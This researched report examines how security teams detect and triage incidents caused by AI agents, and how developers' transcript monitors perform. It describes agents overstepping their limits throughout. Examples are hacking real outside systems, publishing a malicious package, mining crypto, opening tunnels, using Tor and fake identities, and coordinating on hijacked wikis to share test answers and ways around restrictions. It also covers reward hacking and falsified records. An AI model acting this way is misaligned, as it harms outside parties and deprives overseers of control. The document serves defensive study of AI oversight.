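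OpenAI has not disclosed how many port-sweep alerts its hacking tests normally set off, which makes the June decision harder to judge. Letting the run continue is much harder to defend if the 27 June alert was the first of its kind than if responders had already investigated a hundred that month and found only agents attacking their assigned targets. Even then, none of those earlier investigations would have turned up a message board, as this one did.

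## Other incidents, from misread alerts to breaches that raised none

OpenAI's responders found the cause of the June alert but misjudged what it meant. In other incidents, triage failed at different points. One team first suspected the wrong culprits, and another never had an alert to investigate. In some cases, triage largely worked.

### A sound alert and the wrong suspects

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from servers on which a research team was training an AI agent called ROME. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the alerts as severe and varied, with some for attempts to reach the internal network and others for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team met urgently and treated it as a conventional security incident. It suspected badly configured outbound rules or an outside intruder, the same two causes listed on the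 invented ticket form that left agents out.

The violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had initiated these actions itself. Although its tasks required neither, it had opened a tunnel to an outside machine that could have let someone back in, and had used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

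Agents run almost constantly on a training server, so the match between the violations and particular episodes was much better evidence than the fact that an agent was running. The violations also recurred, which probably helped, because after a single burst the team might have tightened the outbound rules and investigated no further.

It also helped that the people who received the alerts had the training records, which a typical SOC would have had to ask for.

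Besides closing the hole, the ROME team searched the logs of its whole dataset for similar behaviour, sorted the results into categories and built training examples in which the agent takes a safe path. A safety team would want to do much the same with an event that reached it. The paper doesn't disclose how many violations there were or how long the team spent on the wrong explanations. It attributes the behaviour to side effects of reinforcement learning. The team established that the task prompts had not asked for mining or a tunnel, but its account doesn't mention any check for planted instructions in the files and packages the agent used, so a hijacking remains possible.

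SC Media dates the alerts to between 3 and 7 March, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's first posting in December 2025. SC Media may have confused the alerts with the news coverage, since Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) appeared on 7 March. The paper gives no date for the alerts.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed

Anthropic received no alert when its models entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It began reviewing transcripts of its tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found the three incidents by the next. On 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that had supplied the test environments. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed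 anything.

In all three incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and the model was looking for a hidden piece of text. The most serious incident involved a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs, the model attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In the last, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

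PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. But they were responding to a malicious package, and Anthropic doesn't report receiving any warning as a result. Anthropic told PyPI about the model's involvement after its own review.

The best evidence was in records that Anthropic and Irregular already had. In the transcripts, the models discussed whether their targets were real. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not. In all four runs against the company with the shared name, the model eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that watching the tests as they ran would have exposed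 the problem sooner.

The fourth incident, in January 2026, went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The July scan had missed it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, partly because Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly.

These incidents were misses because no alert reached anyone who could connect it with a model. In a July post, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it later changed that explanation.

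### An alert that reached the evaluation team

On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The team found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

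At OpenAI nine days earlier, responders had taken more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI was operating on a far larger scale. But AISI's alert was also routed better. It quickly reached people who knew what the agent was supposed to be doing and could read the record of what it had done. Their organisation exists to study model behaviour, so they were unlikely to stop investigating at the network fault.

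Even so, the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The alert came only because the agent used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. If it had kept to ordinary web connections, the same monitoring might well have raised no alert.

Outsiders saw parts of the activity too. A human maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code, though the agent had created fake identities to push for its approval. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI credits its own monitoring with the discovery and doesn't mention a warning from either person. They would have had trouble sending one, because the agent was posing as ordinary users.

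AISI told more of the affected parties than OpenAI did in the wiki case below. Before publishing its report in August, AISI notified GitHub, which helped remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users the agent had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties, worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, and began auditing its past tests for similar behaviour. CyberScoop reported that a private cybersecurity tester had also disclosed that models it was testing had exploited parts of the open internet.

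### Spam on a German wiki

The first person known to have noticed OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, thought their messages were spam. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). tbreak reports that agents first managed to write to the wiki on 24 May 2026, after failed attempts that began on 11 May. The moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, and by mid-June there were thousands of edits in a week. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator deleted pages one by one every evening for six weeks.

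The agents were using the wiki to share answers to test questions and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. The researchers who later found the pages think OpenAI had asked the agents to look things up on the web but had not allowed them to post anything. When the moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent noticed the order and pointed the others to a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

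It was reasonable to label the pages "spam" and delete them. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name, and a volunteer moderator had no transcripts to compare with the posts. As in the triage exercise by Moosmann and colleagues, a person could correctly decide that something was unwanted without knowing what had caused it.

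It is less clear when OpenAI found out. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses associated with OpenAI. The Nightingale Collective, the independent group that investigated the site, inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. That is plausible, though the work could also have ended on schedule. If Nightingale is right, someone at OpenAI probably knew by early summer.

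In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite two people who said that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks before the story appeared on 4 September. They said the officials kept quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. Others told the reporters that attempts to widen the company's investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It later confirmed the wiki incident, but its statement did not give the date the company learned of it.

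Several groups had an interest in knowing:

| Who | What they were told |
|---|---|
| The wiki's host | Helmut Leitner, who provides its hosting, said OpenAI had not been in touch by 9 September |
| The European Commission | It received a report from OpenAI but would not say when |
| Members of the US Congress | Two asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face breach; one of them says it refused to answer |
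| The public | It learned of the case on 4 September, from outsiders who had found the edits in late August |

The date of the Commission's report matters because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. Nolan found no American law that required OpenAI to disclose the case.

OpenAI said it considered the episode misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. The company therefore recognised what the event showed about its models, the step that usually fails when such events are misrouted, but the site's host still heard nothing. Incident response normally includes deciding which outsiders to notify, and a company could easily skip that step if it files an event purely as a research finding. On 16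 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

### What defenders could tell from their own records

Hugging Face did much better than the wiki's moderator at recognising what it was dealing with. The company explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it uses a language model to sort security records and separate real signals from daily noise. The system linked several signals, which revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, completing in hours a reconstruction that would usually take days.

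AI-assisted triage succeeded here, though Bono's experiment with phishing emails showed that it can also hide real attacks when its verdicts are wrong. But OpenAI's agents behaved much like intruders once inside Hugging Face, stealing credentials and moving between systems. An agent that quietly misused access it already had would be harder to detect. The case shows that such a system can work, but not how reliably, because Hugging Face has not published how many false alarms its system raises or how many attacks it misses.

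Hugging Face's alerting may also have been slow at first. The agents moved through several of the company's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the alerts that weekend did not reach anyone that quickly.

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model powered the system or who was running it. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without restrictions, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Both guesses were sensible, but neither covered the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own test. The report would have been useful to a safety team at OpenAI, but Hugging Face could not have known that from the attack's behaviour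 alone.

Hugging Face also had trouble using commercial models in its investigation. Their safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker, so they blocked requests containing real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. A SOC that plans to use a hosted model to analyse an agent's transcript could have the same problem when the transcript contains an attack.

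Analysts at the security company Huntress had the opposite task of clearing an agent of suspicion. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes a developer building two web applications on a Linux computer with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 19 March the developer complained to Codex that the computer's fans were loud. Codex suggested limiting the processor's speed, which quietened them. But the noise came from a hidden program mining cryptocurrency for an attacker, and the program kept running.

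The developer then installed Huntress's monitoring software, which soon raised alerts about both the attackers and Codex. One of Codex's commands checked whether an application was working, but it resembled an attacker looking for services on the machine. When the developer asked Codex to audit and repair the system, its commands set off more alerts. At least two groups of attackers were active on the computer, and one of them stole keys, passwords and other sensitive files.

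Process records alone were not enough to tell the agent's commands from the attackers'. According to the second part of Huntress' *Codex Red*, the analysts also needed Codex's session logs and chat history, which showed what the developer had asked for. They matched these records with the alerts by time. The ROME team had compared the same kinds of records and reached the opposite conclusion, that its agent was responsible.

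Huntress calls this work necessary but time-consuming and doesn't publish how long it took. It sells the services of human analysts, so it has an interest in concluding that AI cannot replace them. The case still gives a good reason to keep agents' transcripts where an intruder can't delete them. In April the attackers deleted more than 40 log files from the computer. If an intruder had also deleted Codex's records, that would have removed the easiest way to tell which commands came from Codex.

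Once analysts knew that a legitimate agent was producing many of the alerts on that computer, they could easily have made the reverse mistake and attributed an attacker's activity to the agent. Nothing in Huntress's account suggests that Codex itself broke any limit.

### How METR chose 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR compiled the list for a risk assessment carried out in February and March 2026 and adds new cases as it finds them.

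| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it | 18 |
| Documents that Anthropic published about its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

An AI agent searched public documents for cases from Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR included every one that had enough detail. In METR's own tests, staff had found more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated, and after a quick review they included only the most interesting. METR left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour.

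These choices make the collection useful for studying what agents do, but not for comparing companies, because a company that published nothing would have no cases to count. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public cases, which may only mean that it publishes more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that Google and Meta also took part in the assessment, yet neither supplied any of the public cases.

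METR used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 to grade each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what the agent did to avoid detection. METR found elements of both in 25 cases. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. Seven of the graded incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself. There is no evidence that this affected the scores, but a second grader from another developer would have been a useful check.

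In none of the 44 cases did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its records. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if somebody had applied it. But these cases are weak evidence about incidents outside the collection, because people would be much less likely to find an incident and report it to METR if the agent had erased the evidence. METR acknowledges that companies may have failed to catch or report much more severe incidents.

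METR has since called on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. A common log would help researchers count incidents as well as explain them, provided that companies recorded how many runs they had searched.

### What case reports cannot count

Calculating a rate requires both the number of incidents and the number of opportunities for them to happen. The accounts of ROME and the German wiki don't give the number of opportunities, and neither does METR's collection. Anthropic and AISI report how many runs they reviewed, but those runs were unusual tests without the normal safeguards against hacking. An ordinary SOC would most need a rate from a company that buys its agents rather than developing them and that went looking for misbehaviour among them, but none of these cases comes from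 such a company.

The dates of the reports are also a poor guide to when agents misbehaved.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth | January 2026 | Staff were assembling transcripts for METR in August |
| Anthropic's first three | April 2026 or later | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review in July |
| German wiki | May and June 2026 | Outsiders searched the web in late August |
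| AISI | 25 to 28 July 2026 | A security alert on 28 July |

A security alert revealed only the last of these incidents. People found the others by looking for them, mostly after the Hugging Face breach prompted them to. The burst of reports in the summer of 2026 may therefore reflect increased searching as much as a change in agents' behaviour.

Incident databases add their own errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries of news reports, including at least three entries on the German wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates their start to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the case with the attack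 on Hugging Face. Counting entries by year would therefore give the wrong number of incidents and the wrong dates.

Investigators soon found more sites with messages from OpenAI's agents. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers believed these agents were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. In *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman collected findings from six investigators or groups, who all put the number of additional sites above ten. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18. Sydney Von Arx, who helped find the activity on DseWiki, counted 23 and said the full extent was unknown.

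The overlap between two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many sites exist, including those neither search found. The estimate is the product of the two totals divided by the number of sites found in both. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. Yoon found 18 sites, and another investigator, Kenneth Russell DeGraff, found at least ten. If nine of DeGraff's ten were also on Yoon's list, the estimated total would be 20. If only five were, it would be 36. These overlap figures are invented, and the real searches were not independent. Many investigators looked for text or usernames that also appeared on the German wiki, so they would tend to find the same sites and miss the same ones, making the estimate too low.

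Even a very large search may miss incidents. Anthropic's second, much wider search found all four known incidents again, but a search with only a 50% chance of finding each one would find all four about one time in 16, if the chances were independent. Anthropic also knew about those four when it designed the search. On 31 August METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, but Anthropic's initial scan had missed one of its four incidents.

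## What developers' monitoring of their own agents has found

Anthropic found its four incidents by reviewing old transcripts. Developers can also have a model read transcripts routinely and pass the suspicious ones to staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this with their internal coding agents before the summer of 2026, but their monitoring of cybersecurity tests was patchy or absent.

### What a transcript monitor reads

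A network or host alert starts from one action on a machine, or a few linked ones. A transcript monitor usually has the whole run: the user's request, the developer's instructions, every command and its result, and the model's written reasoning.

Seeing the whole run helps because individual steps can be harmless on their own. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of a package install, a credential lookup and an outbound request, which look ordinary until someone sees them in sequence. Security tools can also link events, as Hugging Face's system did, but they lack the agent's instructions and reasoning.

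An offline transcript monitor reads the transcript afterwards, while a live one checks each step and may be able to block it. Anthropic's longest affected run lasted about 34 hours, so a monitor that waited for the run to end could have reported the first harmful action more than a day late.

A transcript also contains evidence of why an agent acted, though the model's written reasoning can mislead. In July, Anthropic explained its incidents largely by the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written. Its researchers had since re-run Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but continued much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor can report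 the reason an agent gave, but somebody still has to test whether that reason caused the behaviour.

### Five months of coding agents at OpenAI

OpenAI published results in March 2026 from a monitor that reads the sessions of its employees' coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) explains that these agents are a sensitive case because they can inspect the code behind some of the company's safeguards, and sometimes try to change it. The monitor uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking to review each session within 30 minutes after the session ends, and gives any problem a category and a severity. Staff see only the sessions it flags, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

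Over five months the monitor covered tens of millions of coding transcripts. About 1,000 set off a moderate-severity alert, many because staff were testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently pursues hidden aims. Staff from both the safety oversight and security incident response teams reviewed the moderate alerts. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the message board got the same joint review in June.

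A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, so reviewers have time to read each transcript in full and discuss it. But the count may be low because the threshold for raising alerts is high. Tarre also doesn't say how many of the alerts outside the deliberate tests were real, so the precision is unknown.

In one published case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways round the restriction, some of which disguised what it was doing, before settling on a permitted approach. A SOC would probably have seen a blocked action followed by normal work and closed the ticket. OpenAI's reviewers traced the behaviour partly to the wording of the agent's standing instructions, which they rewrote. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

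The lack of alerts at the highest level is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognised such a case. When a search finds no cases of something rare, the usual 95% upper limit on the expected number of cases it could catch is about three. If the monitor catches every case, the limit for the five months is therefore about three cases of scheming. If it catches one in ten, the limit rises to about 30, and if one in a hundred, about 300. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in real use.

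### Why catching what employees reported proves little

OpenAI's one piece of evidence about recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. It also found others that might have gone unnoticed. But employees report what they happen to see and find odd enough to mention, so this measures recall mainly for conspicuous behaviour.

Suppose agents misbehave in 100 cases, 20 of them obvious, and employees report ten of the obvious ones. A monitor that catches all 20 obvious cases and ten of the 80 subtle ones has a recall of only 30%, even though it flags everything employees reported and 20 cases they didn't.

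Tarre also does not say how many cases employees reported. If they had reported ten and the monitor had caught all ten, its true recall for such cases could still be as low as 74%. Employees are also least likely to notice what an agent does overnight or in a run that nobody is watching, when a company most needs a monitor.

A better test is to plant misbehaviour, so that researchers know how much there is to find. When an agent was told to try to sabotage code changes, OpenAI's latest monitor got a perfect score, though the company warned that the task was easier than real use in several respects. METR's assessment of four developers in early 2026 also used artificial scenarios. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a second-hand summary of that assessment, gives a catch rate above 80%. That rate applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour that the testers thought to plant.

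### The runs outside the monitors' reach

In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored, mostly from bespoke or local setups. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a later review, covering a wider range of activity, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks examining the monitoring system as it stood up to 21 July. They could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers.

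Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) gives METR's main estimate that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. This is compatible with the March figure because the two cover different things. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) explains that the lower estimate is for traffic through the Responses API, an interface that lets programs call OpenAI's models. For Codex, the company's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%.

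| Internal activity at OpenAI | Share within the monitors' reach |
|---|---|
| Coding agents, by OpenAI's count in March 2026 | More than 99.9% |
| Codex, up to 21 July | 99.2% |
| Agents using the Responses API with models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, up to 21 July | Roughly 75% to 94% |
| The July hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face breach | None |

Gaps in coverage limit how much misbehaviour a monitor can catch. If a monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour it reads but reads only 75% of the traffic, it catches about 68% overall, assuming that agents misbehave equally often in all traffic. In practice, the rate probably varies. The July tests, which gave models hard hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, were presumably a small part of OpenAI's traffic, yet they produced its most serious known incident. A company could therefore monitor 99% of its agents' work and still miss the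 most serious misbehaviour.

Rein and Kaufman also found previously unknown weaknesses in the system itself. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. METR also found previously unknown weaknesses in a similar exercise at Anthropic.

### Would the new monitor have stopped the breach?

OpenAI claimed in August that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

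The claim is plausible because the agents did little to hide their plans in their written reasoning, and one described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" while taking part. There were also many agents, with more than 50 on the new message board within hours. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each of 50 transcripts, independently of the others, it would flag at least one 99.5% of the time.

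But OpenAI knew what the monitor had to find. While reviewing past runs, its researchers used what they had learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It is unclear from the company's post whether the version in the paging test had these improvements. If it did, the test shows that OpenAI can now detect a repeat of the July incident, but is much weaker evidence that it could detect a different kind of incident.

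OpenAI also published no false alarm rate with the claim. A monitor that paged staff about every hacking test would have caught the July agents too, but they would have stopped responding to its pages. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know how many pages it would have sent during the same weeks about runs in which nothing was wrong.

"More than a day" may not have been early enough for everyone. Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so a page one day earlier would have arrived on 10 July. An agent had already taken control of a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, on 9 July, and it later used the application as a base for further attacks.

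The claim concerns only the page, not what staff would have done about it. A day's warning would have been enough time even if staff had responded only as quickly as they did on 19 July. But the staff who responded in June had found the message board and let the test continue. A transcript monitor would have given them better evidence, since it could have quoted agents discussing whether their actions were allowed, but it is uncertain whether that would have changed their decision.

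OpenAI has since closed the most obvious gap by requiring monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more powerful Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other work with tools. Severe alerts page researchers as well as security engineers, and responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

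Better monitoring might have helped during training as well as in the July tests. The first message board began in a training run in May. OpenAI was monitoring many of its large training runs before the incident, but it has not identified which ones. The fix needed depends on whether nobody was monitoring the May run, the monitor missed the board, or the monitor raised a flag that did not lead anyone to stop the agents.

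### Anthropic's samples, and what replaced them

Anthropic described a similar gap in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. The company had offline monitoring for its internal coding agents and watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most evaluations it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It concluded that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those in environments run by other companies.

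Sampling works reasonably well for estimating how often common events happen but is poorly suited to finding rare ones. A flawless reviewer who read a random 10% of the 141,006 transcripts in Anthropic's first review would have had a 47% chance of finding at least one of the six affected runs, and about a 6% chance with a 1% sample. Anthropic has not published the size of its samples.

The company had also relied on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence. Staff who believe that an environment has no internet connection have little reason to check every transcript for attacks on outsiders. That assumption made anyone less likely to notice when a misconfiguration connected the environment to the internet.

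Anthropic has since built a classifier that monitors evaluations live. When a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside testers to run a live monitor and to give that monitor the scope of the exercise.

Anthropic modified the classifier for use in training, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags it may learn to avoid being flagged while continuing the behaviour. Despite this change, some high-risk training environments were still on hold at the end of August.

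In September, Anthropic tested several safeguards on its own incidents.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity classifiers from the released model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous autonomous actions | Would have blocked two of the three |
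| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Missed the Mythos 5 incident, caught the others |

These tests have the same weakness as OpenAI's, because Anthropic knew about the incidents when it chose and ran the tests. The miss is the most informative result, because the monitor had accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

In another Anthropic experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands without the preceding transcript. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the results came from real systems. As a possible remedy, a company could therefore run a second monitor that sees an agent's actions and their results but not the agent's explanation. That monitor would be worse at recognising intent and would probably raise more false alarms about harmless tests, so it would make more sense as an addition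 to the first monitor than as a replacement.

Monitoring can also have gaps in ordinary internal use. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance, disclosed by Anthropic, of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal work by its most capable agents. It was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

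### Correct flags that specialists dismissed

Anthropic also uses automated monitors to check its training environments, the practice tasks on which models earn rewards. A faulty environment may be impossible to solve honestly or may reward cheating. The company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correctly flagged environments as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

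These reviewers worked in a queue set up to find reward hacking, so they were familiar with it, as a SOC analyst might not be. Sending a warning to a specialist team means that people who can understand it will see it, but they can still close it wrongly.

During a month-long freeze on changes in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and reinstated them only after repairs. If one environment in ten is faulty, even a crude monitor that catches all the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones will be correct in 69% of its flags. A reviewer should then expect most flags to be real, and has little reason to dismiss them on the grounds that real problems are rare.

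Workload is a more likely explanation. By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide whether each flag was valid. When a reviewer upholds a flag, the environment also goes out of use and someone has to repair it, whereas a wrong dismissal may have no visible consequence for months. Anthropic has not published how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed or why, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissal.

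In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that its monitoring or quality reviews had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment gives some idea of the possible harm, but it does not measure the harm from any single dismissed flag, because a few faulty environments in a large mix would presumably do less damage than 80 together.

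Anthropic's staff handled another warning well in February. They noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. No security rule would have flagged these comments. The staff recognised that the model had wrongly carried the habit over from other tasks. They had also seen other signs of reward hacking, so they undid three days of training and changed the training environments.

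### METR's doubts

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low, partly because monitoring and other safeguards would limit the damage. But where a model is misaligned across many situations without Anthropic knowing, the report rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk had been low in July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of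 the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The doubts about monitoring are more credible because they come from a document Anthropic wrote to show that the risk was low. They also suggest caution about other developers' published monitoring results, which outsiders usually cannot compare with an internal version.

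## What separates an agent's security event from an ordinary incident

Someone has to decide what kind of incident the first warning belongs to, whether it comes from a firewall or a transcript monitor. That decision affects which records staff keep, what they shut down and whom they tell. Response plans already cover outside intrusions, insider misuse and software faults, and an event started by an agent has something in common with all three.

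### Four kinds of incident

| | Outside intrusion | Human insider | Software fault | Agent-originated event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials in use | Stolen, leaked or guessed | The insider's own | The program's own, if any | The agent's own at first, sometimes others it finds |
| Evidence of purpose | Choice of targets and tools | Messages, interviews, work history | None, because a fault has no purpose | The agent's instructions, written reasoning and messages |
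| Whether the cause recurs | On other systems with the same weakness | Rarely, unless the insider had help | Wherever the same version meets the same conditions | Possibly in any copy of the model with a similar task, or any agent that reads the same planted text |
| What to preserve | Logs, disk copies, malware | The same, plus access records and correspondence | Error logs, software version, settings | Transcript, instructions, exact model version and tool settings, plus ordinary logs |
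| Containment | Block the intruder and replace credentials | Suspend the person's accounts | Switch off or roll back the program | Stop the run, revoke its access and consider pausing other runs of the model |
| Who can correct the cause | The system's owner, by closing the weakness | Managers, sometimes the police | The program's developers | The model's developer, or whoever wrote its instructions and set its permissions |

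An agent is partly like an insider, because it starts with access that somebody gave it, and partly like a software fault, because its behaviour can recur across copies.

Researchers can question a model, much as an investigator interviews an insider, by cutting off a saved transcript and inserting a question. Anthropic did this with the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and the answers depended on how the researchers asked. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. Such answers are weaker evidence than a confession. Getting them requires the transcript and the exact version of the model, which a copy of the server's disk may not contain.

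A software fault usually repeats under the same conditions, but a model's behaviour can vary from run to run. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When researchers re-ran the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most runs.

The transcript is not enough by itself either. Wijk and colleagues found that the OpenAI agents that falsified their records ran one command while the transcript showed another. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But a responder can check a transcript against host and network logs only if somebody has kept both.

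Which column of the table applies can depend on who is investigating. For Hugging Face, the July attack was an outside intrusion, although some of it could have looked like internal activity because, as Elastic points out, once an attacker runs code inside a service, the commands may appear under that service's legitimate account. Ping Identity's *What the First AI Agent Hack Showed Us About Identity Security* lists Hugging Face's remedies, which included rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing credentials, and calls them the right moves. They were the right moves for a company that had no access to the model, but OpenAI did have access.

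### Why new passwords may leave the cause in place

In early July, OpenAI withdrew the agents' shared login and rebuilt the server, among other repairs. This might have been enough to stop a thief with a stolen password, but agents soon reached the internet again through a weakness the repairs had not covered.

The agents also changed how they communicated. Their old message board stored messages in files, while the new one stored them in folder names. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents could create those folders using only the access they needed to install software. OpenAI could not have closed that channel by changing a password without also stopping the agents' assigned work.

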